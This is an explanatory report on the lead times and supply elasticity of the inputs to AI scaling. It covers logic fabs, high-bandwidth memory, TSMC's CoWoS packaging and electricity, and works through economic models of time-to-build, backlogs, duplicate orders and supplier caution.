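# Lead times and supply elasticity of the inputs to AI scaling

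## What AI scaling needs and what counts as a lead time

AI scaling means training and running AI systems with more and more computing power. Computing power requires chips, servers to hold them, buildings to house the servers, and electricity. A company that wants much more computing power therefore needs many other companies to produce more of these inputs, and they cannot all do so at the same speed.

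The lead time of an input is the delay between a decision to expand its production and the arrival of the extra output in volume. Its supply elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity supplied divided by the percentage change in price. A higher price cannot add output from new factories until they are built, so an elasticity is meaningful only for a stated period, such as one year or five.

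Lead times also matter for forecasting AI. At any given date, one input limits the total amount of computing power, and adding more of the others would not increase it. Economists call this input the binding constraint. A common argument holds that differences in lead time often determine which input it will be, more than current shortages do. Testing this requires knowing how long each delay is, but people who quote lead times often measure different things.

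### From money to running computing power

AI developers and cloud companies pay for chips, servers and data centers, but they do not usually pay for the factories that make the chips. Even a rich buyer therefore cannot get more factories built unless a chipmaker also decides to build them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips for other firms, planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, as its chief executive C.C. Wei told analysts in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). However, large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.

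An AI chip, or accelerator, begins as a logic wafer, a silicon disc carrying the circuits that do the calculations. A factory called a fab makes chips on these wafers, using machines housed in a dust-free hall called a cleanroom. A fab needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each finished wafer yields dozens of accelerator dies, the small rectangles of silicon that go into the final product. TSMC makes over 90% of the world's leading-edge logic chips, according to *TSMC Arizona*, a web page from the US government agency NIST.

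High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor, supplies the dies with data quickly. Three companies make it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. HBM has become the most expensive part of an accelerator, and Epoch AI estimates that it made up about two-thirds of the component cost by the end of 2025.

Advanced packaging then joins the logic dies and HBM stacks into one accelerator. TSMC's main version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring with far denser connections than ordinary packaging has.

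AI firms can take capacity from other buyers more easily for some inputs than for others. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used roughly nine-tenths of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. The rest of the logic went into phones, PCs and other products. An AI firm that wants more logic wafers can outbid a phone maker for them. This is reallocation, in which existing capacity moves to AI and nobody builds anything. Reallocation can add little HBM or CoWoS capacity because AI chips already use most of it.

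Server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Dell mount the accelerators on boards with ordinary processors, networking equipment and cooling, and fit the boards into racks. The racks go into a data center, a building whose main purpose is to supply computers with power and remove their heat. Cloud companies, AI developers and specialist landlords build data centers.

The last input is electricity. A site with over a million accelerators needs more than a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In most power plants, gas, steam or water spins a turbine, which drives a generator. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the large gas turbines. Transmission lines carry the power over long distances at high voltage, and transformers (unrelated to the neural network design of the same name) step the voltage down to a level the site can use. Transformer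 makers include Hitachi Energy and Siemens Energy. The site also needs a grid connection, which includes both a physical link to the public network and the grid operator's permission to draw power through it. Projects wait in a grid connection queue for study and approval. A developer can avoid some of this by generating power at the data center, known as on-site power.

### Three delays that share a name

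Suppliers, analysts and journalists use "lead time" for at least three different things.

Production time is the time one unit takes to pass through existing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before a finished accelerator ships, and that CoWoS packaging happens roughly 8 weeks before. The HBM must be on hand when packaging begins, so it is also made at least 8 weeks before shipment. Epoch used these estimates to match chips with the supply they drew on, pairing accelerators shipped in 2025 with logic from about September 2024 to August 2025 and memory from about November 2024 to November 2025.

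In a newer version of the method, Epoch AI uses 10 weeks for logic, with a range of 8 to 14, and keeps 8 for the other two. Part of the gap probably comes from a change in what Epoch counts. The newer figure starts when the finished wafer leaves the fab, so it omits the weeks the wafer spends inside. Testing and cutting then take one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more.

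Production time limits how soon chips arrive but has little effect on how many. A fab with a four-month production time can ship every day if it started enough wafers four months earlier. Production time also sets a minimum delay on shifting capacity between customers. If TSMC gave a phone maker's place in the fab to Nvidia tomorrow, the extra accelerators would take about four months to appear, perhaps somewhat longer.

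Quoted delivery time is the wait a supplier states for a new order, and much of it can be queue. Suppose a packaging line handles 1,000 wafers a month, takes two months over each one, and already has orders for 6,000. A new customer waits about six months for a turn and two more for the work, so the supplier quotes eight months. Roughly:

quoted delivery time = backlog ÷ monthly output + production time

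If earlier customers cancel 3,000 of those wafers, the quote drops to five months, even though the production line has not grown. Analysts reported lead times of tens of weeks for Nvidia's H100 accelerator, and fabs wait 12 to 18 months for new equipment, largely from ASML. Epoch AI gives both figures in an essay arguing that longer delays will slow the growth of computing power.

Capacity lead time is the lead time proper, from the decision to expand to delivery in volume. For the imaginary packaging line, it is the time the owner needs to get from 1,000 wafers a month to 2,000, which neither of the other two numbers reveals. Epoch's essay puts it at about two years for a major upgrade of an existing fab and four to five years for a new cutting-edge one. A die that takes 16 weeks to become part of a finished accelerator may thus come from a plant that took more than ten times as long to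 create. The delays also nest. ASML's quoted delivery time for a machine is one component of a chipmaker's capacity lead time, and installation and the ramp come on top of it. (The ramp is the period in which a new plant rises from first output to full volume and good yield, yield being the share of chips that work.)

### When the clock starts and stops

Even capacity lead time has no single agreed measure. In a footnote to the same essay, Epoch AI says it measures a fab's lead time from when investors can credibly signal that they will pay for construction, a starting point it calls fairly vague. The end point is somewhere between the first chips, when yields may be terrible, and production at full capacity.

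The lead time for TSMC's first fab in Arizona depends on which milestones mark its start and end. TSMC (2020) announced the fab on May 15, 2020, and planned to start construction in 2021 and production in 2024. Construction began in April 2021, the building's structure was complete in July 2022 and the first machines arrived that December, according to a company fact sheet reposted in *TSMC Arizona “First Tool-In Ceremony”* (Nenni, 2022). In April 2024 the fab began making engineering wafers, which are used to test the process, as a TSMC executive's remarks in Fortune (2024) confirm. High-volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to TSMC's annual report for that year. The fab was still ramping up production in July 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

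Public funding is another possible starting point for a lead time. The White House finalized a $6.6 billion grant to TSMC in November 2024, according to the Arizona Technology Council.

| Clock starts | To first engineering wafers (April 2024) | To high-volume production (late 2024) | To full volume (not reached by July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public announcement, May 2020 | 3.9 years | about 4.5 years | over 6 years |
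| Start of construction, April 2021 | 3 years | about 3.6 years | over 5 years |
| First machines, December 2022 | 1.3 years | about 1.9 years | over 3.5 years |
| Final grant, November 2024 | already past | about zero | over 1.5 years |

The last row looks odd only because TSMC went ahead without waiting for the subsidy. For a plant that could not start without one, the subsidy's arrival would be a natural starting point. Arizona took about four and a half years from decision to volume production, or a little more, since TSMC must have decided before it announced the plant.

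The end point of a lead time is also disputed. *Arizona's Search for Balance* (2026), a case study, puts high-volume production in early 2025 and describes the fab as roughly a year behind its original schedule, while TSMC's annual report describes it as ahead of schedule. The original target was 2024, so the difference between a December and a January start decides whether the fab met it. An easier target also existed by then, as NIST still listed the first half of 2025. Yield was apparently not the problem, since TSMC reported yields comparable to those in Taiwan from the beginning of volume production. If the lead time ends at good yield, the fab was finished in late 2024, but by the standard of full volume it was still unfinished a year and a half later.

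A lead time taken from past projects can also include waiting that a company in a hurry would skip. The building for TSMC's second Arizona fab was already complete when TSMC wrote its 2024 annual report, but Chen says the production machines will arrive in the fourth quarter of 2026, and TSMC expects high-volume production only in the second half of 2027. Installing facility systems took some of that time, but some of the wait was probably a choice, because TSMC brought the production date forward when customers asked for more chips.

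Announcements can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making lead times look too short. In April 2026, Wei presented a new fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), with volume production due in the first half of 2027, at most about fifteen months later. Liu reports in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that the company has since announced another Tainan fab, with production set for the first half of 2028. Yet Wei also said on the April call that a new fab takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and another one to two years to ramp. The dates fit that estimate if TSMC had started planning or building the fabs well before announcing them.

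### The ranges in common use

The usual claim about AI's inputs is that capital takes months, new packaging and HBM lines take two to four years, fabs take three to five years, and transmission lines and large power plants take even longer.

For fabs, Wei's two stages add up to the same three to five years. Epoch AI's essay instead puts fabs at the top, with four to five years for a new cutting-edge fab and two to three for a very large power plant. But the two estimates cover different steps. The fab figure includes permits and other preparation, which Epoch thinks could add years to roughly three years of construction. The power plant figure is based on construction times, which have historically ranged from two to six years for the largest US plants. Epoch chose the low end because demand from AI may remove some past obstacles.

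Whether buyers face a shortage of electricity also depends on when they started planning. According to the TSMC transcript, Wei told analysts in January 2026 that when he asked a cloud company whether it had enough power, it said it had begun planning its supply five or six years earlier. Such a company has a committed pipeline, meaning capacity already on order or under construction that will arrive whatever anyone decides today. It may notice no shortage of power even if a newcomer would have a long wait.

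## How lead times determine supply elasticity

When demand for an input jumps, supply elasticity measures how much output rises relative to price. If memory prices rise 20% and makers ship 10% more as a result, the elasticity is 10% ÷ 20%, or 0.5. If the elasticity is zero, buyers as a group pay more and get nothing extra.

An input's supply elasticity depends on how long suppliers have to respond, as the English economist Alfred Marshall explained in *Principles of Economics* (1890) using the example of fish. From day to day, supply is whatever the boats have landed, and the price moves with the weather. If a cattle disease makes meat scarce for a year or two, people bring old boats back into use and adapt vessels built for other work, and good wages keep sailors in fishing. If the higher demand lasts a generation, people build new boats and train new crews, and fish may end up cheaper than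 before.

Marshall generalized the example into four periods. In the market period, supply is the stock on hand. In the short period, a few months to a year, it is what existing plants can produce. In the long period, several years, it includes the output of new plants, and over generations knowledge and population change too. Marshall denied that any sharp line separates these periods, partly because the things a trade needs adjust at different speeds. A printing trade, for example, can get more type and presses much faster than it can get more skilled compositors. AI's inputs also adjust at different speeds, so two years after a price rise, a new packaging line may be running while a new fab is still under construction.

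Economists later included construction delays in formal models under the name "time to build". Kydland and Prescott (1982), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, made them central to a model of the business cycle and found that it fitted post-war US data surprisingly well. Altug (1985), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations: Some New Evidence*, estimated a very similar model and got conflicting results. The model left much of the variation in spending on structures and equipment unexplained, even though construction delays ought to matter most there.

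Evidence from single industries is more useful here. Kalouptsidi (2014), in *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping*, studied the market for ships that carry cargo such as grain and ore. These ships take longer to build when many owners order at once. Kalouptsidi inferred what a ship was worth to its owner from second-hand sales, then modeled the market with different construction times. In the model, prices were lower if construction time stayed constant instead of lengthening in booms, and lower still if ships were delivered immediately. Investment was higher but more volatile.

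If delays lengthen when demand rises, supply is least elastic just when buyers most want more. This may not happen in every industry. *The Facts About Time* (Koeva Brooks, 2000) collected construction times for new plants from newspapers and trade journals, and found that they averaged about two years in most industries and did not vary with the business cycle. One likely reason ships differ is that they come from a limited number of yards, whose order books fill up, while many builders can construct an ordinary factory. EUV machines and large gas turbines look more like ships in this respect.

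### One input at three horizons

A simple model connects lead time to elasticity. Let K be today's yearly capacity, C(t) the part of the committed pipeline that has arrived by date t, and R(t) the capacity that suppliers have reallocated from other customers. Until the lead time L has passed, supply is:

S(t) = K + C(t) + R(t)

After that, the plants that suppliers ordered because of the price rise also start to deliver. They can add capacity only at some maximum rate g, because machine makers and specialist builders can serve only so many projects a year:

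S(t) = K + C(t) + R(t) + g × (t − L)

An invented input has a capacity of 100 units a year. Plants already under construction will add 20 in each of the next three years, and at the current price nobody would build more. The price then rises 50% and stays there. Suppliers can reallocate 3 units a year of capacity to this input within six months and 7 within two years, but no more. The lead time for new plants is three years, after which they raise capacity by 30 each year.

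| Time after the price rise | Yearly supply at the old price | Yearly supply at the new price | Increase due to the price | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 110 | 113 | 2.7% | 0.05 |
| 2 years | 140 | 147 | 5% | 0.10 |
| 5 years | 160 | 227 | 42% | 0.84 |

The committed pipeline does not count toward the elasticity, because it would have arrived even without the price increase. Supply in the example grows 47% in two years while the price is 50% higher, so counting all of that growth would give an elasticity of 0.94, about nine times too high. Real AI inputs have had large pipelines, so fast growth in their supply is weak evidence that supply responds to price.

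With a lead time of one year and everything else unchanged, the elasticity would be 0.53 after two years and 1.6 after five. With a lead time of five years, it would be only 0.09 after five years, when the first new plants are about to deliver.

The maximum building rate also limits elasticity. Once suppliers are building as fast as they can, more spending mostly raises the price. If the price had doubled instead of rising by half, suppliers would still have reached 227 units after five years, and the elasticity would have been 0.42.

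### Which stages add up

L is a single number in the model, but a real lead time has several stages. A company recognizes that demand has risen and decides to expand, authorities grant permits, contractors put up the building, engineers install the machines, and the plant ramps up production.

Suppose a factory has this schedule:

- recognizing demand: 6 months
- deciding: 3 months
- permits: 9 months
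- construction: 24 months
- delivery of machines: 18 months
- installation and testing: 6 months
- ramp: 12 months

These steps take 78 months, or six and a half years, if done one after another. If the company orders its machines on the day construction starts, they arrive before the building is ready, and the total falls to 60 months. A company that already holds a permitted site saves another nine months.

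When stages overlap, only the longest one affects the total time. In the 60-month schedule, cutting machine delivery from 18 months to 12 would not bring the factory forward, because the building takes 24. But a company with an empty building has to wait only for machines, installation and the ramp, so each month saved on delivery brings production forward by a month. Some stages cannot overlap, because engineers cannot install machines in an unfinished cleanroom or ramp up a line before it has machines. The *Technology Report* from the consultancy Bain puts the shell of a leading-edge fab at more than two years and the qualification and ramp of its equipment at up to 18 months. Together those come to about three and a half years, within the three to five that TSMC's chief executive gave.

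Overlapping stages also costs money if demand disappoints. Machines ordered early may have no building to go into, and an empty building earns nothing.

Published construction times usually leave out the early stages, which can be long. *Time-to-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects* (Millar, Oliner and Sichel, 2012) found that more than 80,000 US offices, hotels, shops and warehouses spent an average of about 17 months in planning before construction began. Weighted by construction cost, the average was more than 28 months, because large projects take longer to plan. These figures exclude any time before the developer hires an architect. The planning share may be smaller for factories. Millar and colleagues cite a 1960 survey of industrial plants in which planning averaged 7 months and building 15.

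A supplier's own expansion can also add to the total lead time. If a machine maker has no spare capacity and must build a factory before it can serve new customers, much of its lead time comes before theirs. Marshall noted in a footnote that a perfect long period would need time to adjust the factors of production, then the factors that produce those factors, and so on.

### Backlogs and duplicate orders

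A shortage sometimes lengthens delivery times but barely moves the price. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) models a short run in which existing contracts hold prices fixed and suppliers ration what they have in proportion to past deliveries. Elasticity is not much use when the price has not moved, so the quoted delivery time is a better sign of scarcity.

A supplier's quoted lead time is roughly its backlog, including units already in production, divided by its yearly output. Suppose a manufacturer delivers 20 large machines a year, each takes a year to build, and customers are waiting for 80, of which 20 are in production. A new customer waits three years for the other 60 to be started and one more for its own machine to be built, for a total of four years (80 ÷ 20). If the manufacturer could immediately raise output to 30 a year, the wait would fall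 to about 2.7 years, though each machine would still take a year to build.

If the expansion takes two years and customers order 30 machines a year in the meantime, the backlog grows to 100, and the wait is 3.3 years when the expansion is complete. The wait then stays at 3.3 years if orders continue at 30 a year, because the supplier also delivers 30 machines a year. A queue shrinks only if output exceeds new orders, so a long quoted lead time can persist for years after a supplier has expanded. The five to seven years that *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) gives for new gas turbines probably include a good deal of this kind of queueing.

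Some of the 80 orders may not be real. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) explains why. If a manufacturer can meet only half of its orders, it may give every customer half of what they asked for. A customer who needs 100 units then has a reason to order 200. If all customers do this, each gets a quarter of its order, the same amount as before, but the backlog has doubled. Customers may also place the same order with several suppliers, take the first delivery and cancel the rest, as computer makers did with memory chips in the 1980s. When Hewlett-Packard rationed one of its laser printers, its managers could not tell real orders from phantom ones. Resellers canceled many orders once the rationing ended, and the excess inventory and unnecessary capacity cost the company millions of dollars.

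In the example, if a quarter of the 80 orders are duplicates, the true wait is three years. A supplier that treated all 80 as real might build too much.

Orders can mislead even when every buyer is honest. Lee and colleagues, in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), model a buyer whose demand in each period depends partly on demand in the last one. A share ρ, between 0 and 1, carries over, and a random shock with variance σ² comes on top. The buyer sees a jump in demand, expects more of the same, and orders enough to cover the whole wait for delivery. If that wait is v periods:

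variance of orders = variance of demand + 2ρ(1 − ρ^(v+1))(1 − ρ^(v+2))σ² ÷ [(1 + ρ)(1 − ρ)²]

The extra term grows with v, so longer lead times make orders a less reliable guide to how much capacity buyers need. If demand is very persistent (ρ = 0.9) and each period is a quarter, the variance of orders is about 1.3 times that of demand when the supplier fills orders within the quarter (v = 0), and about eight times when the wait is two years (v = 8). The model assumes buyers can return surplus stock for free, which few chip buyers can do, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact multiples.

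It is less clear how much duplicate ordering adds in practice. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* contains direct evidence of hoarding during shortages among 73 stores that share one supplier, but the hoarding raised measures of order distortion by only 6% to 19%. The effect could be larger in chips, because accelerators take far longer to get than the stores' stock. Goncalves (2002), in *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?*, describes multiple ordering during a 1995 microprocessor shortage and notes that shortages can end in excess capacity.

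### Why suppliers hold back

This section has so far assumed that suppliers build as fast as they can once the price rises. Many have good reasons not to, and the cobweb model shows the main one. Producers in the model base their next output on today's price, but that output arrives a period later.

Suppose buyers want 200 − P units at price P, and producers bring 20 + 0.8P units to market one period after seeing that price. The market settles at a price of 100 and an output of 100. Then demand rises to 236 − P. Output is still 100, so the price jumps to 136. Producers respond to 136 and make about 129 units, which sell for only 107. They cut back to 106 units, and the price goes to 130. The swings shrink toward a price of 120 and an output of 116, because supply responds less strongly to price than demand does. If supply responded more strongly than demand, the swings would grow.

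Overbuilding is harder to correct with real plants, because a chipmaker cannot undo a fab the way a farmer can plant less the next year. Output would stay near 129 and the price near 107 until demand caught up.

The cobweb model requires producers to make the same mistake every time, and shipowners seem to have come fairly close to doing so. Greenwood and Hanson (2013), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, found that high earnings led to heavy investment in new ships, and that low returns followed. They could explain the data only if owners both expected demand booms to last too long and underestimated how many ships their competitors would order.

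After such a glut, a supplier may invest too little. According to Bain, chipmakers often pause before adding machinery when a downturn lowers their expectations, and memory makers had heavy losses as recently as 2023. Marshall also warned that if a glut ruins enough producers, few are left to respond when demand revives, and prices rise sharply.

Even a supplier with no bad past experience needs more than a brief price rise, because a plant earns nothing until it opens. For example, a plant might cost $100 million today, open in three years and then run for fifteen. At a 10% discount rate and an ordinary profit of $14 million a year, it is worth about $80 million today, so it is not worth building. If a shortage lifts the profit to $30 million a year but ends within three years, it adds nothing to the plant's value, since the plant is not yet open. If the shortage lasts five years, the plant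 earns the higher profit for two years and is worth about $101 million, just over break-even. If the same plant could open at once, it would be worth about $106 million even at the ordinary profit. *Optimal investment timing in the dry bulk shipping sector* (Gkochari, 2015) similarly finds that removing construction delays lowers the level the market must reach before investment makes sense.

Slight overbuilding can also cost a supplier a great deal. In a power-system model in *Price formation without fuel costs* (2024), average electricity prices rose by 104% when capacity was 5% below the optimum and fell by 63% when it was 5% above. The high price after underbuilding encourages new plants, but an investor who expects others to build as well has to consider how far prices could fall.

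An owner of existing plants has another reason to wait, because a new plant lowers the price all the old ones receive. Crosier and colleagues model an investor who chooses how much effort to put into building new power plants while data-center demand grows. The investor reduces that effort as capacity accumulates, even though demand is still rising. They point to PJM, which operates the grid across 13 US states and the District of Columbia. Its demand forecast for 2028–29 rose by roughly 2 gigawatts, mostly because of data centers, but its July 2026 auction for that year attracted only about 0.5 gigawatts of new resources.

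In the model, one investor owns the entire power supply, which exaggerates the effect. A newcomer with no old plants has no revenue from them to protect. The argument probably applies better to HBM, which only three companies make, than to electricity generation, which outsiders can enter more easily. The weak auction also has other possible causes, including the turbine queue and slow grid connections.

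### Measured elasticities

*Convex Supply Curves* (Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar, 2020) provides the best general estimates of supply elasticity, using data on US industries. Because prices and quantities affect each other, the paper estimates supply from changes in demand that were unrelated to producers' costs. It draws these from foreign import demand, demand from large customer industries, and exchange rates. It then compares industries that had idle capacity with those that had little.

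The reported figures are inverse elasticities, meaning the percentage price rise that goes with 1% more output. The inverse elasticity was close to zero in industries with plenty of idle capacity, about 0.3 in the median case, and between 0.45 and 0.61 near full capacity. Inverting the last two gives supply elasticities of about 3.3 in the median case and 1.6 to 2.2 near full capacity. These short-run figures take existing plants as given.

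The published figures are also far higher than the 0.05 and 0.10 in the invented example, which did not account for idle plants or overtime. This is partly because an industry near full capacity still contains many plants with spare capacity. In the same paper's model, a single plant at its limit cannot increase output and only raises its price. A fab that already runs day and night is closer to that case than to the industry average, so the published figures are probably too high for AI's scarcest inputs.

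The effect of AI demand on electricity prices depends heavily on the time horizon. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026) combines estimates of demand from AI with supply elasticities for PJM from a regression designed to isolate the supply side. It estimates that consumer prices in the worst-affected zone rise by about 13%, and perhaps closer to 25% in the long run, once wholesale costs have passed fully into bills. These figures reflect the cost of running more expensive existing generators.

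*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) separates that effect, the "operating margin", from the "build margin", which includes the new plants and power lines that utilities build for lasting demand. If nothing prevents construction, more demand can lower average prices because more customers share the fixed costs. This happens when the extra cost of serving new demand, including the cost of keeping enough capacity in reserve, stays below today's average cost. Studies that rely on short-run swings in demand miss this effect. But the result assumes that utilities can build, which long lead times prevent for several years.

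Electricity buyers respond slowly to price changes too. *Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive* (2026) pools many earlier studies and finds that a 10% price rise cuts consumption by about 1.6% in the short run and 3.8% in the long run.

No comparable supply estimates seem to exist for advanced logic chips, HBM, advanced packaging or gas turbines, probably because each has only a few producers, their contracts are mostly private, and the AI boom has not lasted as long as a new fab takes to reach full volume. A five-year elasticity for any of them therefore has to be estimated from lead times and assumed building rates, as in the invented example.

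## Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory

Advanced packaging and HBM face quite different supply constraints, although forecasters usually give them a single lead-time range of two to four years. TSMC has nearly doubled or more than doubled its CoWoS capacity each year since 2023, because packaging plants are fairly simple and their machines arrive within a year. HBM is made from wafers produced in memory fabs, and a new fab takes nearly three years from the start of construction to its first volume output. Memory makers can supply more HBM before then, but mostly by making less memory for phones and PCs.

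### What a packaging expansion needs

To expand CoWoS capacity, TSMC needs a building with a cleanroom, machines, and enough substrates and other materials to supply the new line. It then has to qualify the line by showing that the finished packages work reliably.

TSMC is short of buildings for nearly everything it makes. Cliff Hou, a senior vice president, said that the company was building 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere, up from four or five at a time in the past, and that this was still not enough. The market research firm TrendForce relayed his remarks in *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026). *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of TSMC's October earnings call, says that the 13 Taiwanese plants include packaging plants as well as fabs. Suppliers cited in 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) said that crews work around the clock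 at almost all the new sites.

Packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, Chen reported in July 2026 (*TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). By October, the wait for chipmaking tools had stretched to eight months, according to Tom's Hardware (*TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). Eight months is within the July range, so this is weak evidence that waits were getting longer. That is a little surprising, because TSMC's demand for equipment of all kinds rose 90% between the end of 2025 and July 2026.

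In July 2026, machine makers were still waiting to hear how TSMC would divide its orders, and they worried about delivering late. If a machine needs four months of installation and qualification, it must arrive by the end of August 2027 to be in use by the end of December, so TSMC must order it between November 2026 and January 2027. TSMC could therefore still meet a target for the end of 2027 with its orders undecided in July 2026, though the delay could reduce output earlier in 2027.

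The substrate is a small, dense circuit board that sits under the interposer and connects the accelerator to the server. AI accelerators need larger substrates with more layers, which are harder to make. At the event where Hou spoke, the chairman of Unimicron, a Taiwanese substrate maker, described severe shortages and said that key tools and materials come largely from small and medium-sized Japanese suppliers. Such companies may be slower to expand than TSMC, since a new plant is riskier for them. According to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), Nvidia bought substrates early, along with T-glass, a glass cloth used inside them, while shortages of critical components held back Google and others.

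Qualification is probably quick for a line that copies an existing one, but a new technique takes much longer. In 2025 TSMC set up a research line for CoPoS, a successor to CoWoS that uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers. It planned pilot production for mid-2027, and analysts expect full-scale production in 2028 or 2029, three to four years after the research line was set up (TrendForce, *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%*, 2026).

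### CoWoS capacity from 2023 to 2028

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so all figures for how many wafers it can package each month come from analysts and suppliers. The year-end estimates that Epoch AI uses for 2023 to 2025 also appear in Nenni's forum post, *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*.

TrendForce relays an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 for 2026. The bank Mizuho raised its own estimate from 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). Chen reports at least 200,000 for 2027. The only figure for 2028 comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of Taiwanese news drafted with AI, and is the least reliable of the series.

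| End of year | Wafers a month | Growth in the year | Wafers a month added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 159% | 23,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 87% | 32,500 |
| 2026 (estimate) | 120,000–140,000 | 86% | 60,000 |
| 2027 (reported plan) | at least 200,000 | 54% | 70,000 |
| 2028 (reported plan) | 260,000 | 30% | 60,000 |

The last two columns use the midpoint of each range. The ranges are wide enough that growth in 2025 could have been anywhere from 63% to 114%.

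TSMC's own forecast gives a rough check on these figures. In May 2026 the company said that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce. Five years of 80% growth multiplies capacity by about 19, so reaching 200,000 wafers in 2027 would imply fewer than about 10,600 in 2022. That fits reasonably well with 13,000 to 16,000 in 2023.

Growth slows in percentage terms after 2026, but TSMC still adds 60,000 to 70,000 wafers a month of capacity each year. This is consistent with TSMC building as fast as it can. But the 2027 target may be too low. Some in the industry hope for 240,000 to 260,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, according to 东方财富网. TSMC would then add at least 110,000 in one year and reach or nearly reach the 2028 figure a year early.

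### Whether two to four years fits packaging

TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a lead time of two years or more. If expansions took that long, TSMC would have had to decide on everything it added that year by the end of 2022, before the surge in AI demand that TrendForce dates to 2023. Much of the expansion must therefore have taken less than two years.

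Forecasts of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2026 have also risen. In mid-2025, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, expected 88,000 wafers a month, only 26% more than at the end of 2025, partly because shipments of Nvidia's high-end chips were slowing. A year later the usual estimate was about 130,000. TSMC therefore seems to have found an extra 42,000 wafers a month within about eighteen months, more than its entire capacity at the end of 2024. Some of the gap may be forecast error, since DIGITIMES may not have known about expansions TSMC had already decided on. But 东方财富网 says that TSMC also raised its own plan for the end of 2026, from 110,000 to more than 130,000.

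If the building already exists, the machines take seven to nine months to arrive, and installation and qualification take perhaps three to six more, for a total of about 10 to 15 months. A packaging plant that needs a new building on a prepared site might take a year and a half to two years, since TSMC can order machines during construction. In a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, likewise treats CoWoS as a short-lead-time item and much simpler than making chips (Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*).

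"Two to four years" is therefore too high an estimate of the lead time for another CoWoS line. It is reasonable for a new packaging technique such as CoPoS, and may be reasonable for CoWoS if substrate makers have to build new plants first.

### Why packaging stayed short

CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023, even though capacity has grown about ninefold. TSMC's chief executive still called capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026 (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), and it remained short late in the third quarter (Chen 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

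The simplest reason the shortage has persisted is that capacity grew only as fast as demand. At its May symposium, TSMC said that demand for AI accelerator wafers would grow 11-fold from 2022 to 2026. That is about 82% a year, almost exactly the minimum growth it gave for CoWoS capacity.

Accelerators have also become larger, so each one takes up more of a packaged wafer. Engineers measure package size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, 26 by 33 millimeters. According to TrendForce, TSMC now produces 5.5-reticle CoWoS packages and plans 14-reticle packages by 2028. By area alone, a standard 300-millimeter wafer could hold at most 14 of the smaller packages or five of the larger. In practice it holds fewer, because rectangular packages leave unused space along the wafer's round edge.

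However, the fall in the number of packages overstates the loss of computing power. A 14-reticle package would contain around ten processor dies and 20 HBM stacks, so it would do far more computing than a current accelerator. The supply of computing power depends on how many dies and stacks a wafer can carry, and that need not fall much.

The shortage may now be easing. Investors cited by TrendForce estimated that CoWoS supply fell about 20% short of demand in June 2026 and expected the gap to narrow to about 10% by the end of the year. If TSMC could package 100,000 wafers a month in June, roughly halfway between the two year-end estimates, a 20% gap would mean that customers wanted 125,000. If it could package 130,000 by the end of the year, a 10% gap would mean that they wanted about 144,000. Supply would then have grown 30% in half a year and demand 16%. Some of this demand may be duplicate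 orders, which would make the true gap smaller.

This growth is weak evidence about the elasticity of packaging supply, because TSMC expanded in response to customer orders, without a large price increase. In October 2026 it was considering raising CoWoS prices by as much as 20%, according to Tom's Hardware, but by then it had already planned most of its capacity for 2027.

### Packaging outside TSMC

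Companies that package and test chips for others, such as ASE, its subsidiary SPIL and the American company Amkor, have taken on some of the work TSMC lacks the capacity to do. Under the estimate relayed by TrendForce, they would add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, a little under a third of an industry total of nearly 200,000 in 2026. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) attributes much of ASE's growth to TSMC's continuing CoWoS shortfalls.

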